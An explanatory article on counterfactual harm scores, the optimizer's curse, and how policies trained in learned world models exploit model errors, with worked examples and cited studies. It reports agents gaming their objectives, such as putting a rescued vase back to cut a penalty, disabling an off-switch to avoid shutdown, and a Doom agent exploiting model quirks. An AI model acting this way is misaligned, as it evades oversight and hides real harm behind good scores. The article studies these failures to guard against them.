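# How optimizers exploit errors in the models used to compute counterfactual harm baselines

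## How harm is measured against a modelled baseline

A counterfactual harm baseline is the outcome that would have followed if an agent had acted in some default way, such as doing nothing. Definitions of harm often use this baseline, so that an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under the default. A hospital can record how a patient fared after an operation, but it needs a model to estimate how the same patient would have fared without one. When a computer program searches many possible actions for one with low predicted harm, it finds both actions that do little harm and actions whose harm the model underestimates, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

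The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program that recommends drug doses or a robot in a factory. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A world model is a mathematical or learned description that predicts what follows from each action. The default policy is the behaviour the agent is compared with, and the baseline is the outcome that policy would have led to, whether real or predicted by a model. The harm score is the harm computed with the world model by comparing the outcome of an action or policy with the modelled baseline. True harm is defined the same way but uses the real outcome and the real baseline. Nobody can compute it directly except in simulations, where a programmer can rerun an episode with the same random numbers.

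### Counterfactual harm

The underlying idea is philosophy's counterfactual comparative account of harm, under which an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this account into a formula that a learning system can use.

The formula needs a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything about the individual case that the other variables leave out, such as a patient's genes. Once the noise has a definite value, nothing in the model is left to chance, so one can replay a single event under a different action. The calculation starts from what happened (the situation, the action and the outcome) and works out which values of the noise could have produced it. It keeps those values, puts the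 default action in place of the real one, and computes the outcome again. The result is the baseline for that one individual. The harm of the action is then

h(a, x, y) = E[ max(0, U(ā, x, Y′) − U(a, x, y)) | a, x, y ]

where a is the action, x the situation, y the outcome, ā the default action, and Y′ the outcome that would have followed from ā. U is the utility of the person affected. The average E runs over the baselines that remain possible given what happened. Because of the max, a case in which the person would have done worse under the default counts as zero harm and not as negative harm; the formula for benefit, which is the mirror image, picks up those cases. To judge an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes that the model predicts for it.

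Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, as Richens and colleagues prove. It follows that an agent which maximises expected utility is indifferent between two actions if one of them does more harm and brings exactly as much more benefit. Their remedy is the harm-penalised utility

V = U − λh

in which λ sets the degree of harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm as before. At a positive λ, each extra unit of expected harm must bring at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit.

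### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A medical example shows how the formula can distinguish treatments that have the same recovery rate. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so its recovery rate is also 0.8. An agent that considers only recovery rates cannot tell the two treatments apart.

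If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment but would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues build a causal model with independent noise variables for three patient traits. Half of the patients are robust (they recover untreated), 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

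Only patients who are resistant and not robust die under treatment 1. They would also have died untreated, because only robust patients survive without treatment, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. Under treatment 2, allergic patients die whether or not they are robust, and the population divides as follows.

| Type of patient | Share | Without treatment | With treatment 2 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
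| Robust, not allergic | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | lives | lives | neither |
| Robust, allergic | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | lives | dies | harm |
| Not robust, not allergic | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | dies | lives | benefit |
| Not robust, allergic | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | dies | dies | neither |

The expected harm of treatment 2 is therefore 0.1 and its expected benefit is 0.4, a net gain of 0.3 over the untreated recovery rate of 0.5. Treatment 1 achieves the same gain with an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and no harm. The harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 has the higher utility for any positive λ.

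Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example from the same paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty, because the variance of Alice's own investment counts against the trade. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment. An assistant that subtracts harm weighted by λ, with the untouched investment as the default, makes the clever trade once λ exceeds about 12 and multiplies by 20 below that. Market fluctuations cancel out of the harm calculation only because the model applies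 the same fluctuations to both the outcome and the baseline.

The penalty can also change real decisions. Richens and colleagues applied it to a dose-response model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, and some doses cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by 2%. These results strongly support including the harm term, but at λ = 100, an error in predicted harm counts a hundred times as much as an equal error in predicted utility.

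A designer cannot, in general, replace the counterfactual model by adjusting the reward, for example by giving a lower reward for deaths after treatment 2 than for deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove this for any objective that depends only on situations, actions and outcomes, under a mild condition on the person's preferences. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes come about will make a needlessly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. Harm-penalised utility avoids this problem, but the proof assumes that the agent computes it with the true causal model, which Richens and colleagues concede is unlikely to be known in complex domains.

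### Which default, and from when

The formula does not specify which action to use as the default. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If a passing bystander with no duty of care left the patient alone, the natural default is not to treat, which is what the bystander did, so the harm is zero. If a doctor did the same although clinical guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1 and the expected harm is positive. Richens and colleagues regard the default as part of the question about harm, much as the control treatment has to be specified in a drug trial. The default action always has zero harm relative to itself, however bad its results.

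For an agent that acts over many steps, one must also decide when the default begins. Researchers have studied this problem in work on side effects, which are unnecessary changes an agent makes to its surroundings while carrying out a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a general form of the penalty, in which at each step the agent receives its task reward minus a constant times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state.

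The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. One can simply record it, but the penalty then also covers changes that would have happened anyway. In Krakovna and colleagues' toy restaurant environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the environment can't return to its starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt.

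The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. If a person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the eaten sushi is part of the baseline and adds no penalty. This baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so keeping it intact adds to the penalty at every later step. The agent therefore scores best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

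*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the present state on. The comparison restarts at each step, so the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase. But comparing only one step ahead misses delayed effects. In one of the paper's examples, an agent will be shut down within two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the penalty is based on its ability to stay switched on. Comparing one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. Comparing with the shutdown itself gives 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each further step into the future. This is 250 at the paper's experimental value of γ = 0.996. The paper's solution is to use a model to simulate both branches,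 one after the action and one after doing nothing, and compare the outcomes.

Even a baseline recomputed at each step can fail, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent must open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the default policy from the start of the episode, the comparison Turner and colleagues had moved away from.

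These penalties also need a measure of distance from the baseline. Relative reachability measures the average reduction, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of its environment. Attainable utility preservation compares an action with doing nothing and penalises any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the attainable-utility penalty to other scoring functions and adjusts its weight during operation to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

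Unlike the starting state, both inaction baselines are predictions. Turner and colleagues compared definitions of the baseline using planning agents with perfect models of small grid worlds, so these early experiments give little evidence about what happens when such a prediction is wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the dependence on prediction explicit. It sets the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the expected value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and it gives that world its own transition probabilities, about which the designer may be uncertain.

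### Proofs about a model

A modelled baseline matters even more when a safety case depends on it. Guaranteed safe AI, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees instead of assurances from testing alone. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

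The specification may contain causal counterfactual queries. For example, it could require that a policy's expected harm relative to standard practice stay below some limit. The world model then has to supply both the baseline and the outcome. A correct proof would establish that the harm score is below the limit, but true harm could still exceed it if the model is wrong. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent its own uncertainty. They also warn that a proxy for harm that matches our judgements well in normal situations may stop matching them once a system optimises against it.

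### Where a model error can enter

The model supplies three parts of a harm score: the predicted outcome, the predicted baseline, and the coupling, which is the assumption about how one individual's outcomes under two different actions are related. For example, Treatment 2 has a true expected harm of 0.1, but an error in any of the three parts can lower its score.

Suppose the model errs in the predicted outcome and puts the allergy rate at 10% when it is really 20%. The harm score falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A hospital that used the treatment would see twice as many deaths as the model predicted.

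An error in the predicted baseline does not affect the forecast for treated patients. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of patients would survive untreated, when the real figure is 50%. The harm score is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Deaths among treated patients still match the prediction exactly, so only data from untreated patients could reveal the mistake.

A model can have the correct survival rates with and without treatment but the wrong coupling between the two outcomes. The score of 0.1 assumes that allergy is independent of robustness. A model in which only non-robust patients are allergic has the same two survival rates, so trial data on those rates fit both models equally well. In that model, everyone whom treatment 2 kills would have died anyway, so the treatment's harm score is 0.

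## Why the best-scoring option is usually overrated

An agent that chooses the action with the lowest estimated harm will tend to choose one whose harm the model has underestimated, even if the model overstates harm as often as it understates it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A decision maker who takes those estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

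The proof takes a few lines. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and t the option with the highest true value. Then

Vₛ − μₛ ≥ Vₛ − μₜ ≥ Vₜ − μₜ

The first step holds because μₜ is at least as large as μₛ, and the second because Vₛ is at least as large as Vₜ. The true values alone determine which option is t, so the errors in Vₜ average to zero. The average of Vₛ − μₛ is therefore zero or more, and it is strictly positive if the errors ever make another option score higher than t. Ben-Haim (2019) gives the proof in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large. With the signs reversed, it shows that the option with the lowest unbiased harm score does more harm, on average, than its score indicates.

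### How the effect grows with the number of options

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives 1.74 for fifteen options.

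For normal errors with standard deviation σ, there is a simple upper limit on this growth. Let M be the largest of n errors and k any positive number. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(k E[M]) is at most the average of exp(kM). That average is at most the sum of the averages of exp(k × error) over all n options, each of which is exp(k²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln n)/k + kσ²/2

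and the choice k = √(2 ln n)/σ turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 ln n). For independent errors the true average approaches this limit as n grows, but slowly. With 100 options the limit is 3.03σ and the true average is 2.51σ.

The largest of n errors grows faster with n when the errors have fat tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For example, under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³, so the largest of n errors grows roughly as the cube root of n. The table compares this case with the normal one, with both distributions scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

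| Number of options | √(2 ln n) | Expected largest error, normal | Expected largest error, fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | about 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | about 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | about 81 |

A designer who knows only the standard deviation of a model's errors can't tell how much a large search will overrate its best-scoring option, because that depends on the rarest and largest errors. A test on a few hundred cases will mostly miss those errors.

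Options with equal true values are the worst case, because the errors alone decide which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At Δ = 3, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in their original simulation had made the curse look too small, with an expected disappointment of 0.22 at Δ = 1.

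### One hundred equally harmful policies

Consider an agent that chooses among 100 policies, each with a true harm of 1. Harm here is the average utility under the baseline minus the average utility under the policy, so a negative number means a benefit. The errors in the harm scores are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest score then averages

1 − 2.51 × 0.5 ≈ −0.25

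The agent would report that its chosen policy leaves people better off than the default, although the policy does as much harm as each of the other 99. Any single policy has a 2.3% chance of scoring below zero, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If the score cannot fall below zero, as in the formula of Richens and colleagues, the policy looks harmless instead of beneficial.

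A safety limit on the harm score has the same weakness. If the limit is 0.2, five or six of the 100 policies will pass on average, all of them by luck. A wider search makes the problem worse because the lowest score among 10,000 such policies averages about −0.93. Restricting selection, such as by considering fewer candidates, reduces the effect but also the chance of finding a policy that really is better.

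### The error in a difference

A harm score of this kind is a difference between two predictions. *The Optimizer's Curse* has a close relative of it in "value added", which a summary of the paper defines as the estimated value of the best option minus that of a default option. The noise in such a difference depends on how the two errors move together. Write e_B for the error in the predicted baseline and e_Y for the error in the predicted outcome, both averaging zero. The error in the harm score is e_B − e_Y. Its square is e_B² + e_Y² − 2e_Be_Y, and averaging each term gives

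Var(harm error) = Var(e_B) + Var(e_Y) − 2 Cov(e_B, e_Y)

The covariance measures how much the two errors rise and fall together. If both errors have standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ, the harm score's error has standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)). With independent errors this is 1.41s, so the harm score is noisier than either prediction. The standard deviation falls to s at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.45s at 0.9.

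The standard deviation of 0.5 in the 100-policy example could come from independent errors of about 0.35 in the baseline and in the outcome. If those errors instead had a correlation of 0.9, the lowest score would average about 0.60. That is still too low, but the policy with that score would no longer look beneficial.

Shared errors cancel if they add the same amount to both predictions. A model that overestimates every patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, treated or not, still gets the difference right. If an error multiplies both predictions by the same factor, it multiplies the difference too. Suppose a policy raises the risk of an accident from 4% to 6%, and the model halves every accident risk. It predicts a rise from 2% to 3%, which is half the true harm. An error that affects only one of the two predictions doesn't cancel either. This is likely when the default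 is standard practice with years of records and the policy is untried. The error can also be in the prediction for the default, if everybody now receives a treatment and nobody has recent data on untreated patients.

Candidate policies can also share the same errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal true value. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring option is overrated 75% of the time, because at least one estimate is too high that often. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the best-scoring option's estimate is right on average.

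If all 100 policies have the same baseline, an error in it shifts every score equally, so only the errors in the predicted outcomes, about 0.35 each, affect which policy is chosen. The lowest score then averages about 0.11 instead of −0.25. The baseline error is still as likely to raise the reported harm as to lower it. This no longer holds if the agent recomputes the baseline at each step, because different policies lead to different states, each with its own baseline error. The selection can then favour policies whose baselines the model has underestimated.

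### Shrinking each estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as uncertain and combine them with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values that one holds before seeing the estimates. Suppose the prior for true harm is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that each score Ĥ has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The corrected estimate is the posterior mean, the average of the true harm given the score:

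E[H | Ĥ] = m + b(Ĥ − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The factor b lies between 0 and 1 and pulls each score towards the prior mean, m. A precise score keeps most of its distance from m, while a noisy one loses most of it.

Suppose the true harms of 100 policies vary around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the lowest score averages 1 − 2.51 × 0.71, or about −0.77. Here b = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so the corrected estimate is 1 + 0.5 × (−1.77) ≈ 0.11, which matches the average true harm of the chosen policy. The agent has made a good choice, since a typical policy does harm of 1, but the uncorrected score makes it look even better. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point about the curse in general in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says the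 problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision.

An agent can also make a worse decision if some scores are noisier than others. With the same prior, shrinkage moves a policy that scores 0.3 with an error of 0.1 to 0.33, and a policy that scores −0.2 with an error of 1 to 0.76. The second policy has the lower score before shrinkage and the higher score after it, so an agent that used the raw scores would choose the wrong policy.

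The correction works because the posterior mean already accounts for the score. Given everything the agent has seen, the expected true harm of each policy equals its corrected estimate. The agent's choice depends only on what it has seen, so choosing the lowest estimate adds no further bias. *SAGE* (2026), on automatically improving prompts for AI systems, applies the same formula to a measured cumulative gain of 29.4%. The noise in those measurements was larger than the spread of the true effects, so b is below one half.

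The main objection is that this guarantee holds only if the prior and the error model are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains this with a puzzle. A very wide prior barely shrinks the estimates, so choosing by posterior mean is almost the same as choosing by raw estimate, yet only the second is supposed to be biased. The proof of the guarantee averages over true values drawn from the prior, so the bias remains if the true values are less spread out than the prior.

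In the worked example, a designer who believed that τ was 1 instead of 0.5 would use b = 0.8 and estimate the chosen policy's harm at about −0.42. Using half the true σ has the same effect. The formula also fails when errors are fat-tailed. If the prior is normal, an extreme score then probably reflects an extreme error, so the designer should shrink it by a larger fraction than a moderate score. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay recommending the remedy, objected that it is unclear which prior to use and that the adjusted numbers are still estimates.

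One reply is to estimate the prior from the scores, which is called empirical Bayes. The variance of the scores should be about τ² + σ². In the original 100-policy example, where every policy does harm of 1, the scores have a variance of about 0.25. The errors alone would produce that much variance, so the estimate of τ² is close to zero and every score shrinks to about 1, which is correct. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments to make the method less sensitive to a wrong prior. They report less bias and more accurate intervals than existing methods in simulations and in real experiments at Meta.

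In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) found less reassuring results for a common version of the approach, empirical Bayes with a normal prior. They simulated selecting neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility in 50 areas of the United States. The method reduced the bias but did not remove it. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area, and did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted badly.

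Harm scores have a further problem that better estimation of the spread cannot solve. If the modelled baseline is too low by 1 for every policy, the 100 scores will centre on 0 instead of 1. Empirical Bayes will then shrink them all towards 0, and every policy will look harmless. An error shared by all the scores does not affect their variance, so the prior mean has to come from some other source.

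### Correcting the estimate after the choice

Statisticians have also developed corrections that need no prior. Andrews and colleagues illustrate their correction with JOBSTART, a randomised trial of training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The San Jose site raised earnings over the third and fourth years by more than $6,500 per person. A later study tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 other sites and found an effect of −$1,135.

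To see whether the winner's curse could be responsible, Andrews and colleagues simulated trials with similar effects and errors. The usual estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, by a median of almost $2,000. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

Andrews and colleagues base their correction on the fact that the winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's. Given that a site has won, its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true effect at which the observed figure would be the median of this cut-off distribution. The correction is tiny when the winner is far ahead and large when it is barely ahead, in which case the confidence interval can also be very wide. San Jose was far ahead, so the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. The winner's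 curse therefore doesn't explain the failed replication, and Andrews and colleagues conclude that the true effects at the original and later sites differed.

Corrections matter more when the leading options are close together. In the neighbourhood data, the usual method estimated an average gain of 12.25 percentile points in adult income for children who move to the selected areas. A correction that holds for each particular selection lowered this estimate to 8.19 points and widened the average interval from 1.13 to 21.46 points. A hybrid method, which guarantees accuracy only on average over the possible selections, gave an estimate of 10.27 points with an average interval width of 3.58 points.

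A simpler method is to split the data, choosing the option with one half and estimating its value with the other. The second half isn't used to make the choice, so its errors don't favour the chosen option. But splitting the data also leads to a worse choice. In the JOBSTART simulations, it cut the true effect at the chosen site by $514, or about 26%.

No single correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several for randomised experiments and finds that the right one depends on the decision maker's objective and the expected size of the effects. Removing bias tends to increase an estimate's variance, for example. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, extend the conditional approach to errors of less standard form. One application is to the top-ranked models on leaderboards. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023),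 in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive an approximate formula for the bias when a decision comes from an optimisation rather than a short list of options, and subtract it. They describe the curse as closely related to overfitting, in which a model fits random quirks of its training data.

An agent could split its data, train a world model on each part, choose a policy with one model and compute that policy's harm score with the other. This would remove the bias from errors that differ between the two models, but not from errors that both make, for example because both data sets lack the same kind of patient.

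### Random error and systematic error

Random error is enough to cause the optimizer's curse when an optimizer chooses the best-scoring option. Systematic error is error that would remain if someone refitted the model to new data collected in the same way. Both kinds of error make results worse than predicted, and they are easy to confuse.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separated the effect of selection from systematic error in 5,610 highway projects in California, where the state normally awards each contract to the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final cost to $27.65 billion. 131 of the projects had only one bid, so selection among bids could not have caused an overrun in them. They used these projects to estimate the systematic error, and applied a statistical method for missing data to allow for the unknown costs of the losing bids. They attribute 67% of the overrun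 to selection (range 49–82%) and 24% to systematic error (range 0–45%), with the rest unexplained. These ranges are wide, and the result assumes that the bids are spread out in much the same way as the true costs. In their simulations, an analyst who looked only at the chosen options attributed the entire shortfall to systematic error.

If errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the harm of the best-scoring of n options is understated by less than σ√(2 ln n) on average, and a fresh, independent estimate of that option will expose the error. Systematic error has no such limit. For example, a world model might wrongly give a harm score of zero to one policy in a million, and do so again after retraining on similar data. An agent that draws 100 policies at random has a one in 10,000 chance of including that policy, but an agent that adjusts its policy step by step towards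 lower scores, as happens when policies train inside learned models, may reach it almost every time.

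## Policies that exploit errors in learned models

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize total reward, a number the agent receives at each step. In model-based reinforcement learning, many of the trials run inside a learned world model because real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the model because of the model's errors and does worse in reality.

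### From recorded data to a deployed policy

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) describes the usual training loop. The agent acts in the real environment and records each transition (a state, an action and the next state). A neural network, the model, learns to predict the next state from the current state and action by minimising its average squared error on these records. The policy, a second neural network, is then trained in the model. At every step of a simulated episode, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and a reward function scores the step. The program adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward and stops when the total no longer rises. The policy then acts in the real environment again, which adds new transitions to the records for the next round.

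This loop worked on tasks with few variables and simple physics. On harder ones, Kurutach and colleagues found its performance highly unstable, with catastrophic failures. They attribute this to a mismatch between the two stages of training. Fitting a model to records makes it accurate for states like those in the records. Optimising the policy then changes which states the agent visits and pushes it towards regions with little data, where the model's errors can make the policy look better than it is. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as cross-validation, don't help enough because they test the model on more data of the same kind. Kurutach and colleagues also tried testing the policy from fresh starting states to decide when to stop training early, but this wasn't enough because the test used the same model and so had the same errors.

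The return of a policy is its total expected reward. Its predicted return Ĵ is its true return J plus an error e:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Training a policy on a learned model increases the predicted return, which is the sum of the true return and the model's error, even if only the error grows. Suppose a single number x describes the policy, and all the records used to fit the model come from x = 0. The true return is 2x − x², which peaks at 1 when x = 1. The model overestimates the return by 0.75x². At x = 0.1 the overestimate is less than 0.01, so a test near the recorded behaviour would reveal almost no error. But the predicted return is 2x − 0.25x², which peaks at x = 4, where the model predicts a return of 4 and the true return is −8. As training moves x from 1 to 4, the predicted return rises and the true return falls.

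If the model instead underestimated the return by 0.75x², the predicted return would peak at about x = 0.57, where the true return is 0.82. This is 0.18 below the maximum true return, compared with 9 below for an overestimate of the same size.

Another round of data collection would tend to correct the overestimate, because the deployed policy visits the states where the model is wrong. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but in a hospital the new data would come from patients who did badly under the policy.

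### A learned version of a shooting game

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of one scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 episodes exceeds 750.

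Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into a short code, and a second learned to predict the next code and whether the player dies. The controller, which chose the moves, was a linear formula with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, according to the preprint, *World Models* (2018). An evolutionary algorithm tuned these numbers for long survival in the learned copy of the game, and the controller then played the real game.

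In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute these failures to the model's errors in states unlike those in its training data. The controller also received the predictive network's internal state as an input, which they compare to having access to a game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent in this case as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

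They addressed this by making the learned copy more random. The second network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the samples from that distribution are. At higher temperatures, the simulated fireballs move less predictably. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation after each.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
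|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. The score in the model falls steadily as the temperature rises, while the score in the real game peaks at 1.15. A designer who saw only the scores in the model would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, which gives the worst score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose 1.15 because they tested each controller in the real game. The score at 1.15 is higher than the score at 1.00 by about three standard errors over 100 episodes, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the difference, but another training run might give a different best temperature.

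At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters fail to shoot no matter what the agent does, so almost any controller gets a near-perfect score and the evolutionary algorithm has nothing to learn from. Unlike the trick of extinguishing fireballs, this error can be found without any search. If random play were the default policy, the missing fireballs would raise both the predicted baseline and the predicted outcome, and the two errors would mostly cancel in a harm score. The trick of extinguishing fireballs is more serious for a harm score because it raises the predicted survival of the trained controller but not that of the default.

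### Training against several models

A policy can learn to rely on one model's mistakes, but relying on the mistakes of several models at once is harder. Kurutach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task from the same data. Their models differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. At each simulated step, the program picked one model at random to predict the next state.

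Suppose the ensemble has five models, only one of them has a certain flaw, and exploiting the flaw takes ten consecutive steps in that model. The probability that the program picks the flawed model ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so a policy that depended on the flaw would almost never benefit from it.

The program also used the ensemble to decide when to stop updating the policy. After every five updates, it measured the share of models in which the policy had improved. Once that share fell below 70%, the program allowed only a few more updates before it collected new real data. This rule limits how far the policy can exploit an error that appears in a minority of the models.

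Kurutach and colleagues tested the method on six standard tasks in which simulated bodies, such as a swimmer and a humanoid, learn to move. They report that it matched the best model-free methods, which learn from real trials alone, with about a hundredth of the real data. This is strong evidence that ensembles make training in a model more stable. The method offers less protection against errors that all the models share because they learned from the same records. If the records contain no patients with a certain allergy, all five models may predict that the treatment is safe for such patients, and a policy that relies on that prediction would pass the 70% check. Later methods also subtract a penalty from the predicted reward based on how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

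### Short rollouts from real states

A rollout is a simulated run of a policy in a model. In a long rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so an early error can lead the model to states that were not in its training data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) calculated how large this effect can be and used the result to argue for short rollouts.

Their first bound covers full-length rollouts. Let γ be the discount factor, so that 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, or roughly how many future steps matter to a policy's value. Let r be the largest possible reward per step. Two further quantities measure differences between probability distributions by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. ε_m is the model's average error in the states that the data-collecting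 policy visits, and ε_π is the largest difference between that policy and the new one. Then

true return ≥ predicted return − [2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)]

With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε_m = 0.01, the largest possible return is 10, and the bracket is 1.8 for an unchanged policy. If the policy has changed by ε_π = 0.05, the bracket rises to 21.8, which exceeds the largest possible return, so the bound gives no information. Training is only useful if it changes the policy, so the bound is uninformative in most of the cases where someone would want it.

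Janner and colleagues then considered branched rollouts, which start from a real recorded state and follow the new policy in the model for only k steps. Their first bound for branched rollouts was at its best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. That bound assumes that the model's error grows in full proportion to the change in the policy. When they measured the growth, they found that it was slower for models with more training data. Writing ε′ for the model's error under the new policy, they obtained a second bound. Its loss term, the amount by which the true return can fall short of the branched return, simplifies to

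2r[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε′/(1 − γ)]

As the rollout gets longer, the first part shrinks because the new policy controls more of the run, but the second part grows because the model also controls more of it. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps changes the bracket by (ε′ − γᵏε_π)/(1 − γ), so it helps only while ε′ is less than γᵏε_π. If the model's error ε′ is half the policy change ε_π and γ = 0.9, the best length is seven steps.

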